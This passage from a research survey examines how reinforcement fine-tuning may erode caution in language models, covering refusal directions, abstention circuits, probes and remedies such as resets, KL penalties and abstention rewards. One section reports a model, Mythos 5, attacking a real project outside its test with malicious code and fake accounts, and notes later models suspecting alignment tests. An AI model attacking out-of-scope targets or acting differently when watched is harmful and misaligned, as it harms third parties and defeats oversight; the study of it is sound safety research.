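Recognizing a problem only helps if the model then responds suitably, and safety refusal is the response researchers understand best. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted a chat model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. The resulting direction controls much of the model's refusal behavior, and removing it from the activations suppresses refusal.

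Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested whether models use the same direction to recognize questions that break a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined and the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")` raises an error, but models sometimes answer "0" and "True". Du and Hu paired impossible math and code prompts with similar answerable ones and ran them on 11 instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

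They first removed the 100 directions along which activations on answerable prompts varied most, which mainly reflect topic and format. They then subtracted the average remaining activation for answerable prompts from the average for impossible ones. The resulting single direction separated the two kinds of prompt with a mean AUC of 0.939 before the model had written anything. (AUC is the probability that a random impossible prompt scores higher than a random answerable one, so 0.5 is chance.) Difficulty does not explain the result, because the same method separated hard from easy problems with an AUC of only 0.61. Length explains at most part of it, because the AUC was still 0.799 on word problems matched for length.

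The recognition direction was nearly at right angles to the safety-refusal direction, with a mean cosine of 0.087. Du and Hu conclude that the models represent impossibility, but their trained refusal mechanism does not use that information.

The angle is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so most unrelated features are nearly perpendicular. Two perpendicular features can still lead to the same behavior if later layers respond to both. The low cosine also depends on removing the shared topic and format. Without that step, the mean cosine rises to 0.240, and for Gemma-3-4B on code it reaches 0.781.

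Refusal is also the wrong response to a question about an undefined cotangent, since a good answer would explain that it is undefined. Du and Hu therefore built another direction by comparing replies that pointed out the impossibility with replies that answered anyway. Its cosine similarity with the recognition direction averaged 0.40 across six combinations of model and task, so recognizing the problem was partly linked to pointing it out.

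Steering is a more direct test of that link. Adding the recognition direction to answerable prompts made Mistral-7B treat them as invalid more often than adding a random direction did, by 33 percentage points on mathematics and 35 on code. Subtracting it on impossible prompts that the model had handled correctly made it answer 38 points more often on mathematics and 44 on code. The other three models gave mixed results, and strong steering often turned their replies into gibberish. Adding the direction to answerable questions about a passage made the four models treat them as unanswerable only 4 to 24 points more often. A direction for impossible tasks may therefore be weak evidence about the features an agent needs to notice that a request could refer to either of two backups.

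Most of this structure existed before instruction tuning. Du and Hu compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned counterparts on the mathematics prompts. A probe already reached a mean AUC of about 0.98 in the pretrained models. The cosine between recognition and refusal was only 0.037 higher on average in the tuned models, so post-training evidently did not create the separation between the two. But these comparisons do not isolate the effect of a reinforcement stage, and Du and Hu say their findings may not extend to models trained for explicit reasoning.

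The recognition direction is largely separate from refusal, as is the search direction that Yang and colleagues found in Qwen. Evidence that one form of caution has survived fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the others have.

### Late signals and a tendency to answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, traced how ten instruction-tuned models choose between answering and abstaining. Just before the reply begins, a model gives every possible next token a score. The researchers took the highest-scoring token that would start an abstention and the highest-scoring other token, and subtracted one score from the other:

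$$\Delta(x)=z_{\text{answer}}(x)-z_{\text{abstain}}(x)$$

The model leans toward answering when $\Delta$ is positive. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Because every attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, the researchers could estimate how much each contributed to $\Delta$.

To find the components that mattered, they gave each one an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated the training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. The components whose gates resisted this pressure made up a median of 5.2% of each model. Those that favored answering tended to come earlier in the model. Even when a model ended up abstaining, the contributions favored answering through about the first 80% of its depth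 before shifting toward abstaining. On 27% of unanswerable questions, this late shift was too weak to make $\Delta$ negative.

A model can fail like this while still separating the two kinds of question well. Across the models and three benchmarks, $\Delta$ had a mean AUC of 0.811. Suppose a model answers whenever $\Delta$ is positive, and $\Delta$ is normally distributed with a mean of +2 on answerable questions, a mean of −2 on unanswerable ones, and a standard deviation of 3 for both. The AUC is 0.83, and the model answers 25% of the unanswerable questions. If training adds 2 to $\Delta$ on every question, the model answers 50% of them, but the AUC stays the same. A reward that favors guessing could have this effect without removing any information about answerability. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare checkpoints from before and after training, so their results don't show whether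 it does.

Their interventions suggest that an early push followed by a late correction is too simple an account. Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Removing the components that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often and lowered the AUC by 0.17 on average, so those components evidently also help the models distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

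The researchers also trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the circuit's components. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than a rule based on the sign of $\Delta$, and it reduced wrongful abstentions to 12.7%. Some information about answerability therefore reaches individual components but is lost when the model adds their contributions.

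### Restoring abstention with one example

A math problem might ask for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call and say that the rate drops to twenty cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but never give the initial rate. Reasoning models often notice that the initial rate is missing, assume one, and answer in dollars and cents. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B explicitly identified a flaw while reasoning about nearly four-fifths of unanswerable test questions, then gave an unsupported answer to 42.7% of those.

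They tried to correct this by training the model on the payphone problem alone, with no answer and no label. At each update the model writes 32 outputs. A frozen copy of the original model processes the same outputs, but its prompt also contains an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it is not. Training brings the first model's next-token probabilities closer to those of the instructed copy:

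$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $c$ the instruction, $y$ an output of $T$ tokens, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the frozen copy. During each update, the algorithm treats the sampled outputs as fixed. Dividing by $T$ keeps very long outputs from dominating the loss.

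Li and Gu tested the result on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science, of which 404 were unanswerable. The last column gives the share of replies in which the model identified a flaw and answered anyway.

| Qwen3-4B | Correct abstention, unanswerable | Accuracy, answerable | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 42.7% |
| Original, with the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | not given |
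| After ten updates | 86.1% | 87.1% | 4.5% |

The updates raised abstention more than the instruction did, but they also lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Most of that loss came from over-abstention. The trained model abstained on 3.2% of the answerable questions, while the original model abstained on none.

The effect depended on missing information. When the researchers put the initial rate back into the payphone problem and trained on that version, abstention stayed at 45.8%. The effect did not depend on numbers, since five short, non-mathematical prompts about underspecified choices raised correct abstention to 76.7% on average.

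Li and Gu tested whether training had changed the model's recognition of unanswerable problems by fitting linear probes to the original model's activations and applying them, unchanged, to the trained model. The probes' AUC, averaged across layers, was 0.957 before training and 0.955 after. They separated solvable from unanswerable problems about as well as before even though the model's behavior had changed a great deal, which is what the rival explanation predicts.

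Li and Gu's experiment might explain why models lose caution, but it made a model more cautious. That model had already finished post-training, and they had no earlier checkpoint, so the original post-training could have weakened the feature before they measured it.

The experiment shows that a small update can change abstention in many subjects. The gradient on the payphone problem had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the gradient on other unanswerable problems. By the first-order argument that Bottman and Oblomkov use for spillover, an update on one such problem should also change the model's behavior on the others. If ten updates on the payphone problem can spread abstention to graduate-level science, thousands of updates on solvable problems could plausibly spread answering just as widely, with little change to the underlying features.

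### Attacking a target and calling the attack harmful

An agent can show a similar gap between its judgments and its actions. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. According to AISI (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

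Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, so an explicit prohibition had far more effect than evidence of harm.

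Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. In a separate test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. The later Anthropic models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so their better behavior may not carry over to real use.

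These results resemble the probe findings, but they do not show whether the model recognized the harm while it was working, because a direct question may prompt an assessment that the model would not otherwise make. In the replayed runs that ended in an attack, the model's written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. These models could clearly still recognize harm, but that ability may have been inactive during much of the task.

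Sometimes the assessment itself was wrong. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, partly because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human developer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training that favors completing tasks contributed to the behavior, but they had little information about the training and call their evidence indirect. They did not examine activations or earlier checkpoints, so the cause is not established. *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) found that a model can still recognize harm after reinforcement learning that deliberately rewards harmful compliance.

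### A weakened feature can stay readable

A feature with a high AUC still ranks inputs in the right order, but it may have become too weak to affect behavior.

Suppose an agent has an internal feature that tracks whether a request fits more than one target. Its values are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 on clear requests, a mean of 10 on ambiguous ones, and a standard deviation of 2.5 in each case. Later layers make the agent ask a question whenever the value is above 5. The table shows what happens if training changes the feature but not the later layers.

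| Change to the feature | AUC | Ambiguous requests that lead to a question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 98% |
| Gap between the averages halved | 0.921 | 50% |
| All values lowered by 5 | 0.998 | 50% |
| All values cut to a tenth | 0.998 | 0% |

In the last row, the feature no longer influences the agent's behavior, but its AUC is unchanged. Keeping the original probe does not fix this, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The feature could therefore have weakened uniformly even though Li and Gu's two AUCs are nearly identical. Training a new probe at each checkpoint can also obscure a change in the feature's direction, because the new probe can adapt to it. Comparing the original probe's raw scores, as Cao and colleagues did for harmfulness, would reveal such changes.

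### Following probes through reinforcement learning

Studies that apply probes during a reinforcement run test for erosion more directly. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined 13 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model during ordinary training with verifiable rewards. They inserted mistakes into correct solutions to grade-school problems, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to detect the mistake from a later step that depended on it. For the add-3 mistakes, the AUC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, and it varied even less for two other kinds of mistake.

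The same method did find changes at the final answer, where a probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones with an AUC of 0.93. At the reasoning steps, the probe did little better than chance. In this run, reinforcement learning seems to have changed how the model produced its answer much more than how it represented the reasoning steps.

This is good evidence that a useful feature can stay readable through an ordinary training run, though detecting a wrong number differs from noticing a missing one. Bangera and Gupta also appear to have trained new probes at each checkpoint, so the feature could have moved or become weaker. Their first checkpoint comes after 200 steps, the full length of Shi and colleagues' training, so they would have missed any early loss of the feature. The model's accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, which leaves little change in behavior to explain.

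Bottman and Oblomkov avoided the problem of new probes by fitting their probe before reinforcement learning, and it still worked after the model had learned to bluff on logic puzzles. But they had first fine-tuned the model on matched puzzles in which the conclusion either followed or did not. This taught the model the distinction that the probe detects, and may have made that distinction unusually robust. Reinforcement learning also rewarded valid proofs, so working out which conclusions followed could still help the model earn reward. Ordinary mathematics training contains no unanswerable problems, so its reward would do nothing to preserve a feature that detects them.

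## Resets and regularizers as protection for caution

If reinforcement fine-tuning erodes the features behind caution, methods that repair or protect a network's features should help a model stay cautious. Resets, which replace some of a network's weights, are poorly suited to this because they restore the network's ability to learn without recovering what it knew. Penalties that keep a model close to its earlier behavior are more promising. Some have preserved refusals of harmful requests, but most of those tests used supervised fine-tuning and did not measure abstention.

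### Resets in deep reinforcement learning

After tracing their failing agents' problems to the network rather than the data, Nikishin and colleagues gave the network's last layers new random weights at fixed intervals. In some robot agents, they reset the whole network. They kept the replay buffer, which stores the past experience the agent trains on. Scores fell after each reset but soon recovered, and the agents ended up better at Atari games and robot tasks than agents without resets.

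Sokar and colleagues reset only dormant neurons. Their method regularly gives these neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so a reset neuron doesn't affect the network's output until training changes its outgoing weights. Atari agents trained this way had fewer dormant neurons and higher scores, especially when they trained many times on each piece of experience.

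Continual backpropagation, from Dohare and colleagues, replaces a tiny fraction of neurons throughout training, starting with those of lowest utility. A neuron's utility is roughly its average output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Image classifiers trained this way kept learning through thousands of tasks. The method also kept the simulated ant walking when combined with a penalty on large weights.

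Another approach leaves the neurons in place and adds a penalty for moving away from the random starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2$$

Juliani and Ash found that "regenerative" methods, including this one, consistently reduced plasticity loss in mazes and video games, while several other remedies failed.

All these experiments measured how well a network performed or learned. None of them gave the network unanswerable questions or harmful requests to decline, so the results provide no evidence about caution.

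### Why resets transfer poorly

After a reset, a game-playing agent relearns its skill from the replay buffer. A language model in reinforcement fine-tuning usually has no such buffer, because PPO and GRPO discard each batch of outputs after brief use. The model's caution came from instruction and preference tuning, and the fine-tuning run doesn't include those examples.

If developers reset the last few layers of the file-server agent to random weights, the agent would write gibberish. Every attempt would earn zero reward, so GRPO could not improve it. Even if the agent somehow regained its skill, it would do so by practicing on the training requests. If each request had one clear target, the agent would never relearn to ask which backup the user meant.

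Recycling neurons is gentler, but it could erase caution directly. A neuron that responds only to rare ambiguous requests can count as dormant even if it is the agent's only detector of them, and recycling would erase it. Continual backpropagation also includes outgoing weights in its measure of a neuron's utility, but if the neuron's average output is a hundredth of its layer's, those weights would have to be 100 times as large as an average neuron's to give it the same utility.

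Returning to an earlier checkpoint restores the weights that produced the cautious behavior, so the model has nothing to relearn, but it also loses whatever reinforcement learning taught it. How much caution this restores depends on the checkpoint. In *AbstentionBench*, Tülu 3 abstained slightly more just before reinforcement learning than just after it, but the pretrained model abstained much less than either. Going back to the pretrained model would therefore have reduced caution more than reinforcement learning did.

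### Blending toward the base model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, adapted resets to language models. They studied models that had imitated the same examples for so long that reinforcement learning could no longer improve them much. Their method, Rejuvenation, first averages the weights of the overtrained model and the pretrained base model:

$$\theta_{\text{blend}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{overtrained}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}},\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

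It then resets selected neurons. The researchers found the tokens where the overtrained model's certainty differed most from the base model's, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the chosen token's score. For each token, they returned the top 1% of neurons to their base values. The procedure involves no randomness, so it is closer to a partial return to a checkpoint than to the resets of Nikishin and colleagues.

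The table gives average scores on eight mathematics, science and knowledge tests for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes through the imitation data | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then Rejuvenation | 5.4 | 17.5 |

Blending alone brought the final score to 17.0, so the neuron reset added little.

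Rejuvenation cut the model's score almost in half before reinforcement learning began. Its mathematics score recovered because the training rewarded correct mathematics. Scores on science and general knowledge also recovered without direct training, but those questions have right answers too, so a stronger habit of answering would help. The reward would not help abstention recover in this way. Liu and colleagues did not measure abstention or refusal.

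They also tested Qwen3-8B on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. After reinforcement learning, Rejuvenation raised the overtrained model's success rate from 70.3% to 77.0% on retail tasks but lowered it from 19.9% to 17.5% on airline tasks. The retail rules require the agent to get a customer's confirmation before changing an order. But τ-bench scores the outcome of the conversation, so an agent that skipped the confirmation could still pass.

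Blending toward a pretrained model could make a model less cautious, because it shrinks the weight changes that produced caution along with all the others. A better test would be to blend a model that had stopped abstaining with its checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, then measure abstention and accuracy at several values of $\alpha$.

### The penalty toward the reference model

Many reinforcement runs already include a regularizer, the KL penalty. Because it is computed only on the training prompts, it can stay small while behavior on other prompts changes greatly.

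Suppose the file-server agent trains only on clear requests. Before training, it acts on 99% of them and asks a needless question on the other 1%. On ambiguous requests, it asks 80% of the time. The reward favors acting, and the same weights affect its decisions on both kinds of request, so training adds 3 to the log-odds of acting on every request.

| Request | Asks before training | Asks after training | KL divergence |
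|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, in the training data | 1% | 0.05% | 0.008 |
| Ambiguous, not in the training data | 80% | 17% | 0.93 |

With $\beta=0.04$, the penalty on a clear request is about 0.0003 in reward. The divergence on ambiguous requests is over 100 times as large, but the penalty does not include it. If it did, the penalty would be about 0.037 per ambiguous request, roughly four times the most reward the agent could gain on a clear request by dropping needless questions. Even a weak penalty could therefore protect the habit of asking if developers computed it on ambiguous requests.

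*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for safety, measured by the log-probability of the intended replies to safety prompts. If the original model already gives those replies with exactly the intended probabilities, the safety lost in fine-tuning equals the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one on the safety prompts. The formula does not include divergence on the fine-tuning prompts.

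*Two to Tango* (2026) includes a method that measures the divergence between two models on safety-sensitive prompts, without needing safe replies. The method uses this divergence to choose data for supervised fine-tuning rather than to penalize a reinforcement run. The divergence has no gradient while the two models are identical, so the method takes effect only after a short warm-up.

The ordinary penalty may still be useful because divergence on training prompts may be a warning sign of forgetting. *RL's Razor* found that this divergence reliably predicted how much a model forgot, whether the model learned by reinforcement or imitation. The relationship was weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), with a correlation of 0.52. Divergence accounted for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting, and more divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

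Penalizing the divergence has worked less well than these correlations might suggest. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tested penalty weights $\beta$ of 0.001 and 0.01. On mathematics, both settings limited learning and still left larger lasting losses than replaying the model's earlier successful solutions. On coding, the stronger penalty preserved most of the original model's ability to solve a problem within 64 attempts, but only by sharply limiting improvement. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added a similar penalty to supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B. A weak penalty barely changed forgetting, and a stronger one could reduce learning without restoring earlier abilities. Both papers measured problem solving and general abilities, which a model could keep while losing its caution.

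Long runs can weaken the penalty further. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover later methods, explains that training can stall after a few hundred steps because the penalty for departing from a fixed reference model comes to dominate. ProRL (2025) therefore periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training and resets the optimizer's stored state. This doesn't return the trained model to an earlier state, because its weights stay the same.

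Each time the current model replaces the reference model, the penalty no longer applies to any caution already lost. In the earlier example, where the model at first abstains on a hard question half the time, the optimal abstention rate with a fixed reference model is about 8%. If the model trained to that rate becomes the new reference and training again reaches the optimum, the rate falls to 0.7%, and after another replacement it falls to 0.06%. Real runs stop short of the optimum, but even then the penalty no longer holds the model to its original rate.

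### Holding selected weights in place

A developer who has no prompts from earlier training could try to protect the weights instead. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, did this for models that learn several image-reasoning tasks in turn. They first prove a limit on how much reward a model can lose on an earlier task:

$$|\eta_{\text{old}}(\tilde\pi)-\eta_{\text{old}}(\pi)|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi,\pi)}$$

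Here $\eta_{\text{old}}$ is the average reward on the earlier task, $\tilde\pi$ and $\pi$ are the models before and after the new training, $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum output length, and $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token, measured on the earlier task's prompts. The formula shows that divergence on those prompts is what matters, but it is too loose to guide training. With outputs of 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing that the average reward falls by at most 0.1 would require a divergence of at most 0.00002 per token.

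Their method, CPO, approximates this constraint without the old prompts. After each task, it adds the weights that moved most to a protected set. During later tasks, it penalizes the absolute change in those weights, which tends to leave most of them unchanged. After five tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 67.3% with CPO, compared with 55.9% for the best other reinforcement learning method. Protecting an equally large random set of weights gave only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered. Adding an ordinary KL penalty to GRPO raised the average from 48.5% to 52.2%, but Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit from the penalty across three model sizes.

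CPO also left the score almost unchanged on POPE, a test in which the model says whether an object appears in an image. The score was 87.2 before training and 87.1 after CPO, but 83.7 after GRPO. Not reporting absent objects is related to caution, but POPE gives no credit for abstaining.

CPO does not protect what the model learned earlier, including its caution, during the first task, because the protected set is still empty. Later the set contains weights that mattered for the new tasks. To protect caution, developers could initialize the set with the weights that changed most when the model learned to refuse and abstain, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

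Comparing remedies by task accuracy also doesn't show whether they preserve caution. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compares regularization, plasticity restoration and replay by how close they bring a model's accuracy to that of a model trained on all the reasoning tasks together. A model could do well on that measure and still try to answer every unanswerable question.

### A penalty along the safety direction

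Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, protected activations rather than weights. They paired 520 harmful requests with a refusal and with a compliant reply, and took the average difference in activations at each layer as the safety direction $\hat S_\ell$. During fine-tuning, they penalized any movement along it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\left((h_\ell-h_\ell^{\text{original}})\cdot\hat S_\ell\right)^2$$

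Here $M$ is the set of protected layers, $h_\ell$ and $h_\ell^{\text{original}}$ are the activations of the model being trained and the original model, and $\gamma$ was 0.5. Activations can still move in every other direction, whereas Proximal Feature Optimization limits all movement in the last hidden layer. The penalty also acts on the model being trained, while Yang and colleagues' search penalty is computed from a frozen copy.

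They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with and without the penalty, to imitate 10,000 worked examples of reasoning. GPQA tests graduate-level science, and AIME 2024 has 30 competition mathematics problems.

| Model and measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, harmful replies | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| 3B, GPQA | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| 3B, AIME 2024 | 4.2% | 5.8% | 3.8% |
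| 7B, harmful replies | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| 7B, GPQA | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 10.4% | 10.8% | 15.0% |

The penalty restored the original rate of harmful replies, but perhaps partly by limiting what the models learned. With the penalty, the 3-billion-parameter model did no better than the original on GPQA or AIME 2024. In the larger model, harmful replies were concentrated in responses with long reasoning, and the penalty made the model write fewer of those. The larger model's AIME 2024 score still rose, so reduced learning may not be the whole explanation. Comparing the penalized models with models trained for less time to the same reasoning scores would help settle this.

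In the smaller model, Zhu and colleagues first applied the penalty to layers 20 to 26. Movement almost stopped there but continued in later layers, and harmful replies did not return to their original rate. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 solved the problem. However, they used the same safety tests to decide whether to extend the penalty and to report the result, which could make the result look more reliable than it is.

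After ordinary fine-tuning, a probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, so the models had not lost the ability to recognize harm. A separate probe trained to predict whether the models would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. These results fit the rival explanation.

All the fine-tuning was supervised. The safety problem did not appear in Gemma, Ministral or a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, as judged by the researchers' criterion of lower safety with reasoning preserved. The penalty also might not protect abstention. Du and Hu found that the direction for recognizing impossible questions is nearly perpendicular to the one for safety refusal, so a penalty that protects the refusal direction would leave the other almost free to move. Protecting several forms of caution would probably require a direction for each.

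### Curvature

Even if the first training updates leave caution alone, later ones may not. Springer and colleagues explain this with curvature, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. A model with two weights shows the idea. Let $x$ control skill at the task and $y$ control refusal, with both starting at zero, and suppose the fine-tuning loss is

$$L(x,y)=-x-c\,xy.$$

At the start, the gradient for $y$ is zero, so the first update changes only $x$. But as $x$ grows, the gradient for $y$ becomes $-cx$. After a short training time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $ct^2/2$. If moving $y$ reduces safety by $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$, the loss of safety is about $\lambda c^2t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16.

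Springer and colleagues prove that safety loss grows at least this fast early in training under three conditions. Safety must depend mainly on a few sensitive directions in the weights, the first gradient must be nearly perpendicular to them, and curvature must bend later updates toward them. Their experiments support the first condition. They also found that full fine-tuning generally did more harm when the weight changes overlapped more with the sensitive directions. But they did not measure the bending, because it required too much computation. All their fine-tuning was supervised.

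The paper concludes that existing defenses, such as removing the part of an update that lies along sensitive directions, are fundamentally insufficient, which goes further than its proof. In the two-weight example, removing the $y$ part of every update would keep $y$ at zero. The proof measures drift along a fixed set of directions, so it mainly counts against defenses that check only the first gradient. Defenses applied at every step could still fail if the sensitive directions change during training. The paper calls for methods that track those changes but does not test one.

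Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ASAM with ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA adapters in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. ASAM is an existing method that favors solutions where small weight changes barely affect the loss. The table shows results for a Llama 3.1 8B model that had first learned to refuse every harmful request in the test.

| Method | Unsafe replies after 100 harmless examples | Unsafe replies after 5,000 | MMLU accuracy after 100 |
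|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% | 47.2% |
| ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 65.3% |

LoRA protected refusal much better than ASAM, perhaps because ASAM flattens the loss on the new task, which need not make refusal less sensitive to weight changes. But the ordinary fine-tuning was unusually destructive. It used only 100 harmless examples, yet accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell 16 points from 63.1%, which should not normally happen. A lower learning rate might have protected refusal without either method.

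Ten examples of refusal brought unsafe replies back to zero after the 100-example training. Guo and colleagues infer that the model had kept its representations of harm and lost only their connection to refusal. The fast relearning fits that explanation. However, they tested general ability with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which might not reveal whether the model had started refusing ordinary requests.

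A model can also learn caution in a way that makes it harder to remove later. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed the reinforcement learning stage that teaches safety. Their method, FRPO, optimizes the worst average reward among all models within a certain KL divergence of the current one. This is equivalent to replacing the average reward with

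$$-\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right],$$

which gives more weight to bad outputs as $\lambda$ gets smaller. Suppose one model always earns a safety reward of 0.9, while another earns 1 on 95% of its outputs and 0 on the rest. Ordinary training prefers the second, whose average is 0.95. With $\lambda=0.1$, the first model scores 0.9 and the second only 0.3, because later fine-tuning could make its occasional unsafe outputs much more common.

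Sabbaghi and colleagues report that FRPO substantially reduced the loss of safety in several models after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning result makes FRPO more relevant here than the safety-direction penalty or ASAM, though the reward it protected was for safety, not abstention. Developers have to use FRPO during safety training, so it cannot restore caution that a finished model has already lost.

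## Rewards and training data that teach caution

Developers can also change the reward itself so that it no longer works against caution. Several such rewards have made language models abstain far more often, though the models usually also abstain on some questions they could have answered. Shi and colleagues instead mixed unanswerable problems into the training data, which requires knowing in advance which problems are unanswerable. A penalty for wrong answers doesn't require this, so it can also teach a model to abstain when an answer exists but the model doesn't know it.

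### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets $-c$ and abstaining gets 0. As with Kalai and colleagues' scoring rules, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability $p$ of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% at $c=1$.

The penalty changes how GRPO treats an abstention. In the earlier example of a group with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the mean reward at $c=1$ is −0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.86.

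| Output | Number | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 1 | +1.60 | +1.73 |
| Wrong answer | 5 | −1 | −0.73 | −0.58 |
| Abstention | 1 | 0 | +0.44 | −0.58 |

GRPO now makes abstention more likely on this question. If five answers had been correct and two wrong, the abstention's advantage would have been −0.44, because answering would have earned more on average than abstaining. But the penalty has no effect in a group without an abstention, because rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as 1 and 0. So the penalty, however large, can't teach a model to abstain if the model never does so during training.

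Wei and colleagues used this three-valued reward with $c=1$. The table shows their averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four sets of factual questions. The ordinary reward treats abstentions as wrong answers.

| Setting | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| From memory | Ordinary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| From memory | Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
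| With retrieved documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With retrieved documents | Ordinary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With retrieved documents | Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with the ordinary reward, the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the model answered from memory and by 7.8 points when it had documents. It also reduced wrong answers by 43 and 29 points, respectively. Abstention became more selective during training, rising on questions where no sampled answer was correct and falling on questions where at least one was.

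The reward for abstaining determines how confident a model must be before answering has the higher expected reward. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 put this threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%, and on one of the benchmarks the model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but their overall score, correct answers minus wrong ones, also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

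The penalty for wrong answers is hard to set because a model's accuracy changes during training. Bottman and Oblomkov tested penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that initially got 70.1% of its answers to grade-school math problems right. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining earn the same expected reward when the penalty is 2.34 points. With a penalty of 2.9, abstaining was initially the better choice, but the model still answered 94% of the problems at the end of training because its accuracy had passed the required 75% within 40 steps. With a penalty of 9.4, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77 to 80%, and its answers disappeared from the training samples within 80 steps. Some of those problems were probably easy enough to be worth answering despite the higher penalty, so the model seems to have learned one policy for all problems rather than judging each one. Che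 and colleagues' proof describes the same danger.

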